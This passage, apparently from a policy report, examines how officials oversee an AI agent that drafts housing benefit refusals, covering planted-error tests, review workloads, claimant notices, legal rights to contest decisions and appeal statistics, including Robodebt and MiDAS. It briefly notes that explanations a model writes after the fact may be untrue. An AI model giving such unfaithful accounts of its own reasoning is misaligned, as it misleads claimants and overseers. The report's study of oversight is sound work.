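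If 20,000 of the agent's 200,000 draft refusals were wrong, and the planted errors were typical of the real ones, officials would stop about 6,000 and approve the other 14,000. The separate results for visible errors and omissions are more useful for deciding what to fix, because telling officials to read drafts more carefully might help them catch visible errors, but they would catch few more omissions unless they also opened the payslips.

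Researchers have built similar tests for software agents. The test sets in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) include deliberately omitted requirements and substitutions that change what a program does. AI helped create the examples, and people checked them. The housing agency could produce new planted cases the same way whenever the model changes, and officials would be less likely to recognise them.

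The agency must remove every planted case before a notice goes out. It should also tell officials that such cases exist, without identifying them. Knowing this may make officials more careful, which is good for claimants, but the measured catch rate would then apply only while the tests continued.

### The arithmetic of attention

Seven full-time staff can approve 1,000,000 decisions a year if they spend 40 seconds on each. Reviewing each decision for ten minutes would take about 167,000 hours a year, or roughly 100 full-time staff. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that the cost of effective oversight can undermine the reason for using agents.

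If officials spent ten minutes reviewing each claim instead of half an hour deciding it themselves, they would still save about two thirds of the staff time, not counting the cost of the agent. The saving would disappear only if a proper review took nearly as long as making the decision, which is possible in complicated cases.

The agency could also have its officials spend more time on riskier decisions. EDPS (2026) says that high-risk processing needs more formal and robust oversight, while a lighter approach may be enough for lower risks. Reviewing only the 200,000 refusals, at ten minutes each, would take about 20 staff. If officials instead spent 20 minutes on each of the 10,000 refusals with an irregular payment and two minutes on each of the other refusals, the reviews would take about 9,700 hours, or six staff. That is slightly less time than the agency spends approving every decision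 at 40 seconds each.

Two minutes is enough to open a payslip but not to investigate a difficult claim. In the earlier sampling example, most wrong refusals were in the larger group. Under this plan, nobody would read the 800,000 approvals, so the agency would have to rely on random samples to find benefits it had wrongly granted.

Officials also lose concentration. An official who takes 40 seconds per draft reviews 90 an hour, most of them correct. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating staff, teaching them to recognise fatigue and preserving their skills in the underlying work. A new official who only approves drafts may never learn how to treat back pay. The agency could have each official decide some claims every week without seeing the agent's work. If another person checked those decisions, the auditor could also compare the officials' own error rate with their error rate when they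 use the agent.

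## What must a person be told, and be able to do, to contest a decision?

The housing claimant knows that 900 of the March pay was back pay, which the agent and the official both missed. One phone call could correct the refusal. But the claimant would first have to learn that the agency had counted the 900 as regular income, and then reach somebody who could change the decision. Many legal systems give people at least some of the rights they need to do this, but some of those rights no longer apply once an official approves the agent's draft.

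### Seven steps from a refusal to a remedy

To contest a decision, a person has to:

1. Learn that the agency has made a decision and that an agent took part in it.
2. Understand the grounds, meaning the facts the agency relied on and the rule it applied.
3. See the evidence, including anything the agent found and set aside.
4. Submit a correction, with any new documents.
5. Reach a reviewer who has the power to change the result.
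6. Have the effect of the decision suspended in the meantime.
7. Get a remedy, such as payment from the date of the claim.

A wrong refusal can go uncorrected if any one of these fails. For example, an excellent explanation is little use to a claimant who receives it after the deadline to request a review.

The housing claimant could win without knowing that an agent took part, but knowing this would help them decide which mistakes to look for, such as a misread payslip or a missing page. It could also help an advice centre that saw ten similar refusals to connect them.

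People contesting a decision have a harder time seeing the evidence when an agent has summarised it. Kerry Thornhill points out in Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026) that if the IRS's fraud agent left a letter out of its summary, the taxpayer might never find out. In Thornhill's invented example, a taxpayer sends a lease, a utility bill and a letter from her employer to prove her new address, and is told only that her reply did not resolve the concern. She can't tell whether the IRS employee saw her employer's letter, so she doesn't know whether to send it again.

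The reviewer also needs the original documents, because a second official who reads the same summary will probably make the same mistake. Gizmodo reports that the IRS is bringing in AI agents to support its Office of Appeals and its Taxpayer Advocate, which helps people in disputes with the agency. An agent that only looked up old rulings would do little harm, but one that summarised the taxpayer's evidence could leave out the same letter that the first summary omitted.

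Suspending a decision helps somebody who already receives a benefit, because the payments continue. A new claimant, such as the housing claimant, has no payments to continue and needs provisional ones instead, which the agency may want back if the refusal is upheld.

Designers of agents have written little about these later steps. Of the 63 public papers and documents that Shi and DiFranzo examined, only two clearly showed a way to repair an agent's mistake, and only one a way for people to challenge it. They chose documents with plenty of technical detail, and most were research papers, so the count doesn't show how many public bodies offer a review. They also point out that an organisation can have a complete log while the person affected has no reference number to use when asking about it.

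### A notice the claimant could use

The agency could send a notice of one sentence: "We have refused your claim because your income of 2,400 a month is over the limit of 1,800." The claimant might remember receiving 2,400 in March and assume that the refusal is right. A more useful notice might read:

> We have refused your claim for housing benefit. If you think we are wrong, tell us by 2 May, free of charge. You can get this benefit if your regular income is 1,800 a month or less, not counting one-off payments. We recorded your regular income as 2,400 from your March payslip, which shows basic pay of 1,500 and back pay of 900. We also have your February payslip but did not read it, because the March one is newer. An AI assistant (number 27 in the public register) read your March payslip and drafted this decision. An official approved it on 2 April without opening the payslip. The Head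 of Housing Claims is responsible for the decision. You can correct our figures or send new documents online, by phone, by post or at any of our offices. You can also ask for a copy of everything we hold on your claim, including the record of what the assistant did. An official who has not worked on your claim will read your original documents and can change the decision. While you wait, you can ask for provisional payments, but you may have to repay them if the refusal was right. If it was wrong, we will pay you from the date you applied. If you still disagree after the review, you can appeal to an independent tribunal. Please quote reference HB-7.1-12:0048213.

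The short notice gives the claimant only the outcome, the total and the limit, so the claimant has to find out everything else. The longer notice lets the claimant see that the agency counted back pay even though one-off payments don't count. An attentive official would notice the same contradiction before sending the notice, so the longer version might prevent some mistakes as well as expose them.

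This depends on how the agency produces the notice. Ordinary software should copy the payslip lines into the notice from the document reader's output (entry 5 of the log). If the agent instead writes the notice from its own finding in entry 6, it will probably give the total of 2,400 and leave out the back pay again.

The agency won't like the sentence about the official who didn't open the payslip. It can avoid printing it by having officials open payslips.

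A clearer notice will also bring more challenges, some of them against correct refusals. If an extra 2 per cent of the 200,000 refused claimants asked for a review, the agency would have 4,000 more cases. At half an hour each, they would take 2,000 hours, or a little more than one official's working year, which seems a modest amount of extra work. The length of the notice is a more serious worry. Some people will stop reading after the first paragraph, so the draft gives the deadline there. The agency should test the draft on real claimants before adopting it.

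### Rights that depend on automation, and rights that don't

In most of the laws compared here, the right to an explanation or a human review depends on how far the agency automated the decision, while in American constitutional law it depends on what the person stands to lose. This difference affects claimants whose file an AI agent prepared for an official.

The table covers two EU laws, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act, and national rules in Britain, Canada and Finland. The last row covers due process, the US constitutional duty to follow fair procedures before taking away someone's property, which can include a benefit.

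| Law | What triggers the right | What the agency must disclose | If an agent only prepares the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A decision with legal or similarly significant effects that rests solely on automated processing | That it was automated, the logic involved and the likely consequences | Unsettled; the right to see one's own data applies anyway |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on a high-risk system's output, with significant effects that the person considers harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Covered, unless the system is exempt as preparatory |
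| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | Not covered if an official is meaningfully involved |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A federal system makes an administrative decision or supports one | Depends on the system's impact level | Covered if the system assists the official's judgment |
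| Finland's Administrative Procedure Act | An authority settles a case automatically | That it was automated, besides the usual reasons | Outside the automation rules; ordinary duties apply |
| US due process | Government takes away a protected benefit | The reasons, and how to be heard | Makes no difference |

### SCHUFA and the official's signature

The CJEU held in the SCHUFA case that Article 22 prohibits solely automated decisions in principle, so a person doesn't have to object before the ban applies. The ban doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or EU or national law authorises the automation and protects the person's rights.

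A benefits agency would normally rely on an authorising law. Article 22 spells out minimum safeguards only for contracts and consent, but the court held that an authorising law must also at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their side and challenge the decision. A statute that allowed the housing agency to automate refusals without these safeguards would therefore not be enough.

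The agency would answer that an official approved the refusal, so it wasn't solely automated. The claimant could reply by citing the SCHUFA judgment, in which the court treated a credit score as a decision in itself when a bank relied heavily on it. Boardman, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, reads the judgment as bringing some preparatory steps within Article 22 (*CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*). The same reasoning could cover an agent's drafts if officials nearly always approve them.

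A good argument against stretching the judgment that far is that the credit case involved three parties. SCHUFA said that only its clients made decisions, and the court noted that a client generally couldn't explain a score it had not calculated, so the applicant would have had nobody to ask for an explanation. The housing agency runs the agent and employs the official, so it can explain what both of them did. But it could still evade the ban by adding a meaningless signature, and the court was also concerned about evasion.

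Whether Article 22 applies depends largely on whether the official "draws strongly" on the draft, and a commentary published by Mondaq raises the question of what that phrase means in practice. The planted-error test described in the previous section would be better evidence of such reliance than the approval rate. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers the relevant data. An official who spends 40 seconds on a draft and opens no documents would probably not meet that standard, so Article 22 should apply to the housing refusal. An official who read the payslip and worked out the income independently would meet it.

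### What Dun & Bradstreet had to explain

The same court considered what people should learn about an automated decision in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which produced the assessment, told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally. The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, although the assessment had led to the refusal.

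The CJEU ruled that a company that had assessed a woman's credit automatically had to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025, the court's summary of the judgment). Handing over an algorithm would not be enough. The court explained that people can't properly give their side or contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

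The words "actually applied" raise a difficulty when an agency uses a language model. The housing agency can report from its log which payslip lines the agent read, what income it recorded and what limit it compared that income with. But the agency can't truthfully explain why the model labelled the total as regular income. The logged facts would probably satisfy the court's test, since the claimant could use them to find the mistake. An explanation the model wrote afterwards might not satisfy it, because the explanation could be untrue.

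The company also argued that its methods were trade secrets. Under the judgment, a business that makes this claim has to give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests. An Austrian rule normally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret, but the judgment held that EU law doesn't allow such a rule. The housing agency's vendor therefore can't end a dispute by calling its prompt confidential.

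The housing claimant might get more from the right to check their own data, which the court elsewhere in its judgment distinguished from the explanation. That right comes from the opening words of Article 15 and applies even if an official made every choice in the case. The claimant could use it to obtain the payslips and the agency's recorded figure of 2,400, and then ask for a correction under Article 16.

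When a person asks an agency to correct a figure, the agency normally has a month to reply and can take up to two more in complex cases, so the deadline for an appeal may pass first. Correcting the figure also doesn't automatically reverse a refusal of housing benefit unless the law on that benefit provides for it.

### Article 86, and a possible change to Article 22

The AI Act deals more directly with decisions that an official signs. Under Article 86, a person can ask for an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system's output, even if a human made the decision. Organisations must also tell people when they use such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Both provisions will probably matter to benefit claimants only from December 2027, when the high-risk rules start to apply to benefit systems.

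An agency can't claim the exemption for preparatory tasks if its system profiles people. EU law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone's life, including their economic situation. An agent that judges whether a person's income is regular may well be profiling, while one that only sorts letters by date probably isn't.

Article 86 gives the claimant a right to an explanation, but it doesn't suspend the decision or require a human to reconsider the case. The claimant would still need to rely on the GDPR or the housing benefit law for either of those.

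Article 22 could still change. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the EU's data laws, and AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objects that they would abandon the article's general ban and make automated decisions easier. The digital rights network EDRi found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early draft from the member states seemed to have dropped this change. The member states announced their agreed position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament should settle its position in February. Parliament and the member states will then negotiate.

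### Britain, Canada and Finland

Britain has already relaxed its version of Article 22 of the GDPR. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation may fully automate most significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, so a disability benefit would be harder to automate than a housing benefit.

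These safeguards apply only if no human was meaningfully involved. If the housing official's 40 seconds count as meaningful involvement, the claimant loses all of them but keeps the ordinary right to personal data and any review or appeal that benefits law provides. The agency therefore has a reason to exaggerate its officials' involvement. The government can make regulations on which kinds of involvement count, and could rule out approvals by officials who have not opened the evidence.

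Canada's directive avoids this problem because it covers systems that assist an official's judgment as well as those that replace it. Federal institutions rate each system from level one to level four by its likely impact, and they must notify people before using it. From level two upwards, they must give anyone refused a benefit an individual explanation that covers the system's role, the data and criteria it used, its output, and the main factors behind the decision. At levels three and four, a human must make the final decision.

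The longer housing notice would come close to meeting these rules. However, the directive is government policy, not a statute, so a claimant may not be able to win in court just by showing that an agency broke it. It requires institutions to tell people about existing ways to challenge a decision, but it doesn't create new ones or stop a decision from taking effect during a challenge.

Since 2023, a Finnish authority may decide a case automatically only by applying rules that people have written in advance. An official must first assess anything that needs individual judgment. The person affected must also be able to ask for reconsideration free of charge, and a human must handle the request. The authority doesn't have to offer this if it grants what the person originally asked for.

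A program that compared a verified income with the limit could satisfy these rules. The housing agent could not refuse claims on its own, because nobody wrote a rule in advance for how it interprets each payslip. But Finland's rules, like Britain's, leave a gap when the agent prepares the file and an official decides. The special conditions for automation then don't apply, and the claimant has only the ordinary rights to reasons and a review.

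### American due process

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York had to offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stopped their payments. Recipients had to be told the reasons and allowed to present evidence and question witnesses against them. An impartial person had to decide the case based on the evidence from the hearing and explain the result. The court was worried that an eligible person could lose the means to live while waiting for a later hearing.

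Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court set out a more flexible test. Judges weigh three things:

- how much the decision matters to the person
- how likely the current procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help
- the cost to the government and its other interests

The court decided that the government could stop George Eldridge's disability benefit before a full hearing. The benefit did not depend on financial need, the decision rested largely on medical reports, and he could have a hearing later and receive back payments if he won.

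The longer housing notice does well under this test. The claimant may need the benefit to pay rent, the notice would expose an obvious error, and the agency already has the information in its log. An oral hearing before every refusal would be harder to justify. At two hours each, 200,000 hearings would take 400,000 hours, or a year's work for about 230 officials.

The housing claimant might not get due process protection, because *Goldberg* and *Mathews* concerned people who were already receiving benefits. The Supreme Court has not settled whether new applicants have the same constitutional rights, though several lower courts have extended protection to them. Benefit statutes often provide separate appeals. Where due process applies, the agency owes the same notice and hearing whether an AI agent decided the case or only prepared the file. But the claimant has no general constitutional right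 to know that an agent took part.

Two disputes over care for disabled people show what these rights can achieve when a state relies on software. Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, cut many of the budgets, and at first withheld the formula as a trade secret. In 2015, a federal appeals court in *K.W. v. Armstrong* upheld an order blocking cuts until the state sent adequate notices. The following year, a judge found the formula so unreliable that using it violated due process. The state had discarded much of the data it collected for the formula because the data contained errors.

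Arkansas replaced nurses' judgment with a formula that assigned people to groups with fixed hours of home care, and some people lost many hours a week. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie*, a federal judge found that the state's notices to these people were inadequate. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against the formula because the state had not properly told the public about the change. The challengers could make that argument without proving that any particular person's hours were wrong.

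### The formula, the facts or what would change the result

These cases don't settle what a good explanation should contain. In the Dun & Bradstreet dispute, an expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to hand over the formula, the customer's data, and the value it had given her for each factor. The expert also wanted a list of scores the company had produced with the same formula over a year, so that the customer could check whether it had told her the truth. This concern was reasonable, because what the company had told her didn't match its own assessment. The CJEU preferred a concise explanation for the customer and left an authority or court to inspect any secret material.

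To contest the decision, the housing claimant needs to know which facts the agency used, which document they came from and which rule it applied, including what "regular income" means. With that information, anyone who can read a payslip can find the mistake without knowing how the model works.

The CJEU also suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result. This works well for someone with a credit score, who may have no other way to know which of many factors mattered. It is less reliable for the housing claimant. "You would have qualified with a regular income of 1,800" is true, but the claimant might conclude that the only way to qualify is to earn 600 less.

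The agency could instead remove one payslip line at a time and report whether the decision changes. Removing the back pay leaves an income of 1,500, and removing the basic pay leaves 900. Either change would make the claimant eligible and reverse the refusal, so the test can't identify the line that the agency should have left out. The claimant still needs to be told the rule that one-off payments don't count.

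How the system works matters more when a fault affects a whole group. In Arkansas, the litigation revealed that the software had handled cerebral palsy incorrectly. A person who received only their own assessment answers and new care hours could hardly have discovered this. For an AI agent, the equivalent of the software's workings would be the prompt, the test results and the logs of similar cases. The housing claimant can win without these, but a lawyer for all 2,000 people whose back pay the agent misread would need them to show that they were refused for the same reason.

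## Do appeals find the errors that automated systems make?

Appeals find some errors but miss most, because most people who receive a wrong decision never challenge it. Suppose, as in the sampling example, that 20,000 of the housing agency's 200,000 refusals are wrong. If internal reviews count as appeals, a year might look like this.

| | Wrongful refusals | Correct refusals | All refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
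| Number | 20,000 | 180,000 | 200,000 |
| Share appealed | 8% | 2% | 2.6% |
| Appeals | 1,600 | 3,600 | 5,200 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 90% | 5% | 31% |
| Reversals | 1,440 | 180 | 1,620 |

The reversal rate is 31 per cent, about three times the true error rate of 10 per cent. But the agency has corrected only 1,440 wrongful refusals, and the other 18,560 stand. Reviewers have also reversed 180 refusals that were right.

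An auditor can't work out the error rate from the appeal figures. If an agency wrongly refused 20,000 claims and 8 per cent of those claimants appealed, it would receive 1,600 appeals against wrongful refusals. It would receive the same number if it wrongly refused 40,000 claims and only 4 per cent of those claimants appealed. With 3,600 appeals from other claimants in each case, its published figures would be the same, although it had made twice as many mistakes in the second.

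Changes in the reversal rate are hard to interpret too. Suppose the agency adopts the longer notice from the previous section, and the share of wrongly refused claimants who appeal doubles to 16 per cent. The reversal rate then rises to 45 per cent, although the agent makes no more errors than before. If managers were judged on that rate, they would have a reason to keep the notice obscure.

Wrongful approvals never appear in these figures because a claimant who receives money by mistake has no reason to appeal. In US unemployment insurance, a former employer can appeal a payment, but nobody has that role in the housing case.

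### What published appeal rates leave out

None of the three sets of real appeal figures below separates decisions that involved AI from the rest, so they can't show how accurate AI is.

The first example comes from Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of the US health programme for older and disabled people. Some treatments need the insurer's approval in advance, which is called prior authorisation. In 2024 insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests. Patients and doctors appealed against 11.5 per cent of the refusals and won 80.7 per cent of those appeals, according to the American Hospital Association's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024*, which summarises work by the health research group KFF.

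That comes to about 380,000 reversals. If the refusals that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, insurers would have made nearly 3 million more mistakes. The real number is probably lower, because doctors are likely to appeal their strongest cases, but the appeal figures don't show how much lower.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that insurers reversed 67 per cent of appealed refusals in 2025. The newer figure doesn't prove that anything improved, because it covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests. KFF notes that a reversal might mean the insurer should have approved the request at the start, or only that the doctor had left out a document. Insurers also don't have to publish the number of appeals, so one that reports reversing 0 per cent may have rejected a thousand appeals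 or received none.

The reversal rate also depends on what happens after the first appeal. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Two other insurance markets in KFF's study have no automatic independent review, and insurers there reversed only 47 and 43 per cent of appealed refusals. Federal inspectors have suggested that the prospect of independent review makes insurers consider the first appeal more carefully.

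In the UK, people who claim Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, must ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to reconsider before they can appeal. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) follows 3.6 million initial decisions in England and Wales from 2021 to 2025. DWP changed the award in 16 per cent of the reconsiderations it completed, while tribunals changed the decision in 65 per cent of the cases they heard.

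Some of that difference comes from selection, because people who appeal after a failed reconsideration may have stronger cases. Tribunals may also hear evidence DWP never had. But if DWP had judged its accuracy by its own reconsiderations, it would have missed many decisions that judges later changed.

The third set concerns asylum. Judges allowed 39 per cent of the asylum and protection appeals they decided in April to June 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). But judges decided only 45 per cent of all immigration appeals that closed in those months, so a reversal rate based on their decisions leaves out more than half. Another 29 per cent were withdrawn, some perhaps because the government gave way, and the tribunal struck out 17 per cent because nobody had paid the fee.

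| Decisions | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeed | Share of all decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage refusals, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | About 9% |
| Initial PIP decisions, 2021 to 2025 | 7% | 65% of those heard | 3% |
| UK asylum refusals, April to June 2026 | Not given | 39% of those a judge decided | Not given |
| Housing refusals (invented) | 2.6% | 31% | 0.8% |

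The PIP row includes people who received an award and appealed for a higher one, so it isn't a row of refusals alone.

### Robodebt and the limits of winning a case

A government can lose appeals for years without correcting the fault that led to them, as Australia's did with Robodebt. The scheme, which began as a pilot in 2015, looked for people who had been overpaid welfare. It involved no AI. Software compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply better evidence, the software divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

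Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefit for the other half. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Although the student had truthfully reported no income while on benefit, the software would treat A$1,000 a fortnight as undeclared income and calculate a debt. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, but few people who need benefits for part of a year have such steady earnings.

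Recipients then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were several years old. Some appealed and won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt. He reached the same conclusion in several other cases that year. (Carney has since written about the tribunal's successor in *Is the new Administrative Review Tribunal 'match fit' for the next test?*)

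Each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, so other recipients had little chance of learning about them, and the decisions didn't bind other tribunal members. The winners had no reason to take their cases further. The government could have appealed to a higher level, where a published ruling would have made the problem hard to ignore, but it accepted its losses and continued to use averaging.

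The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017 and criticised how the scheme treated people, but didn't settle whether income averaging was lawful. The Royal Commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman. The social services department had held internal legal advice since 2014 that averaging did not comply with the law.

Court cases finally ended the practice. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the government avoided a ruling by reducing her debt to zero. Deanna Amato then brought another case, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt had no lawful basis, more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling.

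In May 2020 the government promised to refund about 470,000 debts. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement that included A$112 million in compensation. The judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

### MiDAS and the fraud findings nobody appealed

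Michigan made a similar mistake with unemployment benefits. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) could accuse a person of fraud and start collecting money without any official looking at the case. According to the court opinion in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*, available on Justia, the software flagged a case, sent a questionnaire, decided the case with a logic tree (a fixed series of tests), issued a notice and began collection.

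Averaging caused many of the false accusations. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, employers reported pay by quarter. If they didn't break it down by week, MiDAS divided it equally among the 13 weeks. Someone who earned $650 a week for six weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned $300 in every week of the quarter, including the seven weeks on benefit. If the person didn't return the questionnaire, or chose certain multiple-choice answers, the software found fraud (*Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, Sixth Circuit, 2023).

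MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases (Michigan Public's *State review*, 2016). The state re-reviewed 22,427 of them and found that 20,965, or 93 per cent, were not fraud (Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*, 2017).

A later, fuller review, reported in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covered 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Reviewers reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator, or about 44,000 in all. Appeals had resolved another 4,955 cases, about 7 per cent of the combined total.

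The 44 per cent is more evidence that human involvement doesn't make a decision reliable. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's progress report on these staff-handled cases, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), attributed 72 per cent of the reversals to averaged wages. An investigator who started from those wages had the wrong facts, like the official who approved the housing refusal.

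A reversal didn't always mean the person had been entitled to the money. According to the Talent Investment Agency, most of the reversals in the full review involved people who had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. The agency had an interest in making that point, but its figures concern fraud and don't measure the share of people who owed nothing.

Appeals had given warning that Michigan's automated system was making errors. The state's auditor found that fraud findings were upheld in only 8 per cent of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The auditor also found that poor notices had prevented people from appealing in time. Those who did appeal joined a queue of unemployment cases that peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015 (FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment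 agency's computer failed* (2016)).

Even a prompt appeal might not stop an agency from collecting money. In December 2014 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the hearing office returned his case to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. Three months later the agency accepted that he had been eligible all along, declared its findings void and then returned his money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held by four to three that he and others could seek damages because they had no other adequate remedy.

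The state agreed to a $20 million settlement, which received final approval in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024)). The settlement reached only some of the victims. The agency had first estimated that MiDAS affected more than 40,000 people, but an earlier ruling on time limits excluded anyone whose money the state had first taken before 9 March 2015. According to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*, that left 8,205 eligible people, of whom 3,206 filed claims.

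### Getting a ruling to someone who can stop the system

Carney understood what was wrong with Robodebt but had power only over the debts in front of him. An appeal can help people other than the appellant only if its result reaches someone who can change the system or switch it off. At the housing agency, that person is the Head of Housing Claims, whom the agent registry lists as the agent's owner.

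If 8 per cent of the 2,000 claimants with misread back pay appeal and 90 per cent of those appeals succeed, there will be 144 reversals a year, or fewer than three a week. If many reviewers share the work, they may all miss the pattern. If reviewers noted the faulty log entry, as an auditor would for sampled cases, ordinary software could count the reversals by cause and agent version and alert the Head of Housing Claims when ten share a fault. At that rate, the alert would come a little over three weeks after the first reversal.

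The alerts should start with internal reviews, because appeals take much longer. UK social security appeals that closed in April to June 2026 took 37 weeks on average, while the median PIP reconsideration for a new claim took 43 days in April. The housing agent would misread back pay for about 240 more people in 43 days and about 1,400 in 37 weeks.

The count should also include cases that the agency concedes before a hearing. DWP conceded 19 per cent of appeals against initial PIP decisions, and 45 per cent of those that followed a later review of an award. Concessions help claimants, who get their money sooner. But if nobody counts them, an agency can use them to hide a fault, as the Australian government did for a while by cancelling Masterton's debt.

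An agency could still ignore the alert, so the law could require it to choose, within perhaps two months, between applying the ruling to all similar cases and challenging it before a higher tribunal that publishes its decisions. In the meantime, the agency could stop issuing refusals that depend on the disputed method. The Australian government neither applied Carney's rulings to all similar cases nor challenged them before such a tribunal.

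To apply a ruling to similar cases, the housing agency would have to reopen refusals that nobody had challenged. It could find the back-pay cases in its logs, recalculate the income and pay everyone who qualified. This would help the 1,856 back-pay claimants who hadn't won an appeal. Michigan's full review reversed nearly nine times as many fraud findings as appeals had resolved, which is a strong argument for reopening cases.

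Michigan's reviewers struggled to get weekly pay figures from employers. The housing agency would have an easier job if it had kept the payslips and the document reader's output. The agency might also find that it had overpaid some people. Making them repay because somebody else had won an appeal would be harsh, so the law could allow automatic reopening to raise an award but not to lower one.

Appeal results are less suitable for retraining the agent. They contain many wrongful refusals but almost no wrongful approvals, so an agent trained on them might learn to approve too readily. The agency could instead add the reversed cases to its test claims, along with wrongful approvals from its random samples.

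If an agency won't reopen cases itself, a class action can make it pay many people at once, but it's a poor way to detect faults. The Michigan settlement received final approval more than eight years after MiDAS stopped making fraud findings alone, and time limits excluded most of those affected.

An ombudsman can act sooner, because a few complaints may be enough to start an investigation of the whole system. But ombudsmen usually can't force an agency to follow their recommendations, and in the Robodebt case the Ombudsman had to rely on what officials disclosed. With direct access to the decision logs, the Ombudsman could have relied less on officials and checked what they said more easily. In the housing case, an ombudsman with that access could search the logs for cases involving back pay without asking the agency whether back pay was a problem.

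### Appeals written with AI

Chatbots may help with the biggest weakness of appeals, which is that so few people make them. If they tripled both appeal rates at the housing agency, to 24 per cent of wrongful refusals and 6 per cent of correct ones, reviewers would receive 15,600 appeals and correct 4,320 wrongful refusals instead of 1,440. At half an hour each, the additional appeals would take 5,200 hours, the work of about three officials. That seems little work for correcting another 2,880 refusals.

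The result would be much worse if chatbots encouraged only people with weak cases to appeal. If the appeal rate rose to 10 per cent for correct refusals and stayed at 8 per cent for wrongful ones, the agency would receive 19,600 appeals without correcting any more wrongful refusals. The reversal rate would fall to 12 per cent.

Caseloads have risen. The first and third rows below come from *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly*, the second from Guy and Tomlinson's *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* (2026), and the last from The Next Web's *Australia's workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload increase*.

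| Body | New cases or workload | Change |
|---|---|---|
| UK social security tribunal | 46,000 appeals, April to June 2026 | Up 55% in a year |
| Judicial review, England and Wales | 2,630 applications, January to June 2026 | 3,647 in the whole of 2025 |
| UK employment tribunals | 14,000 single claims, April to June 2026 | Up 28% in a year |
| Australia's Fair Work Commission | Total workload | Up 70% in three years |

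It is less clear how much AI contributed to this. Mr Justice Chamberlain, who heads the court that hears judicial reviews, suspects that people without lawyers are using AI to file claims. The Fair Work Commission, which hears workplace disputes, also considers AI a contributing factor. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. But UK employment judges describe the evidence that AI contributes to more complex claims as anecdotal, according to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026).

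PIP appeals rose by 52 per cent in a year. Over roughly the same period, DWP decided 9 per cent more claims and the share of new claims that succeeded fell from 43 to 37 per cent, so refusals rose by about a fifth. DWP also completed 42 per cent more reconsiderations, which claimants need before they can appeal. These changes explain at least part of the increase in appeals, and could account for much of it even if nobody had used a chatbot. They don't explain why appeals over Disability Living Allowance, a separate benefit, nearly tripled.

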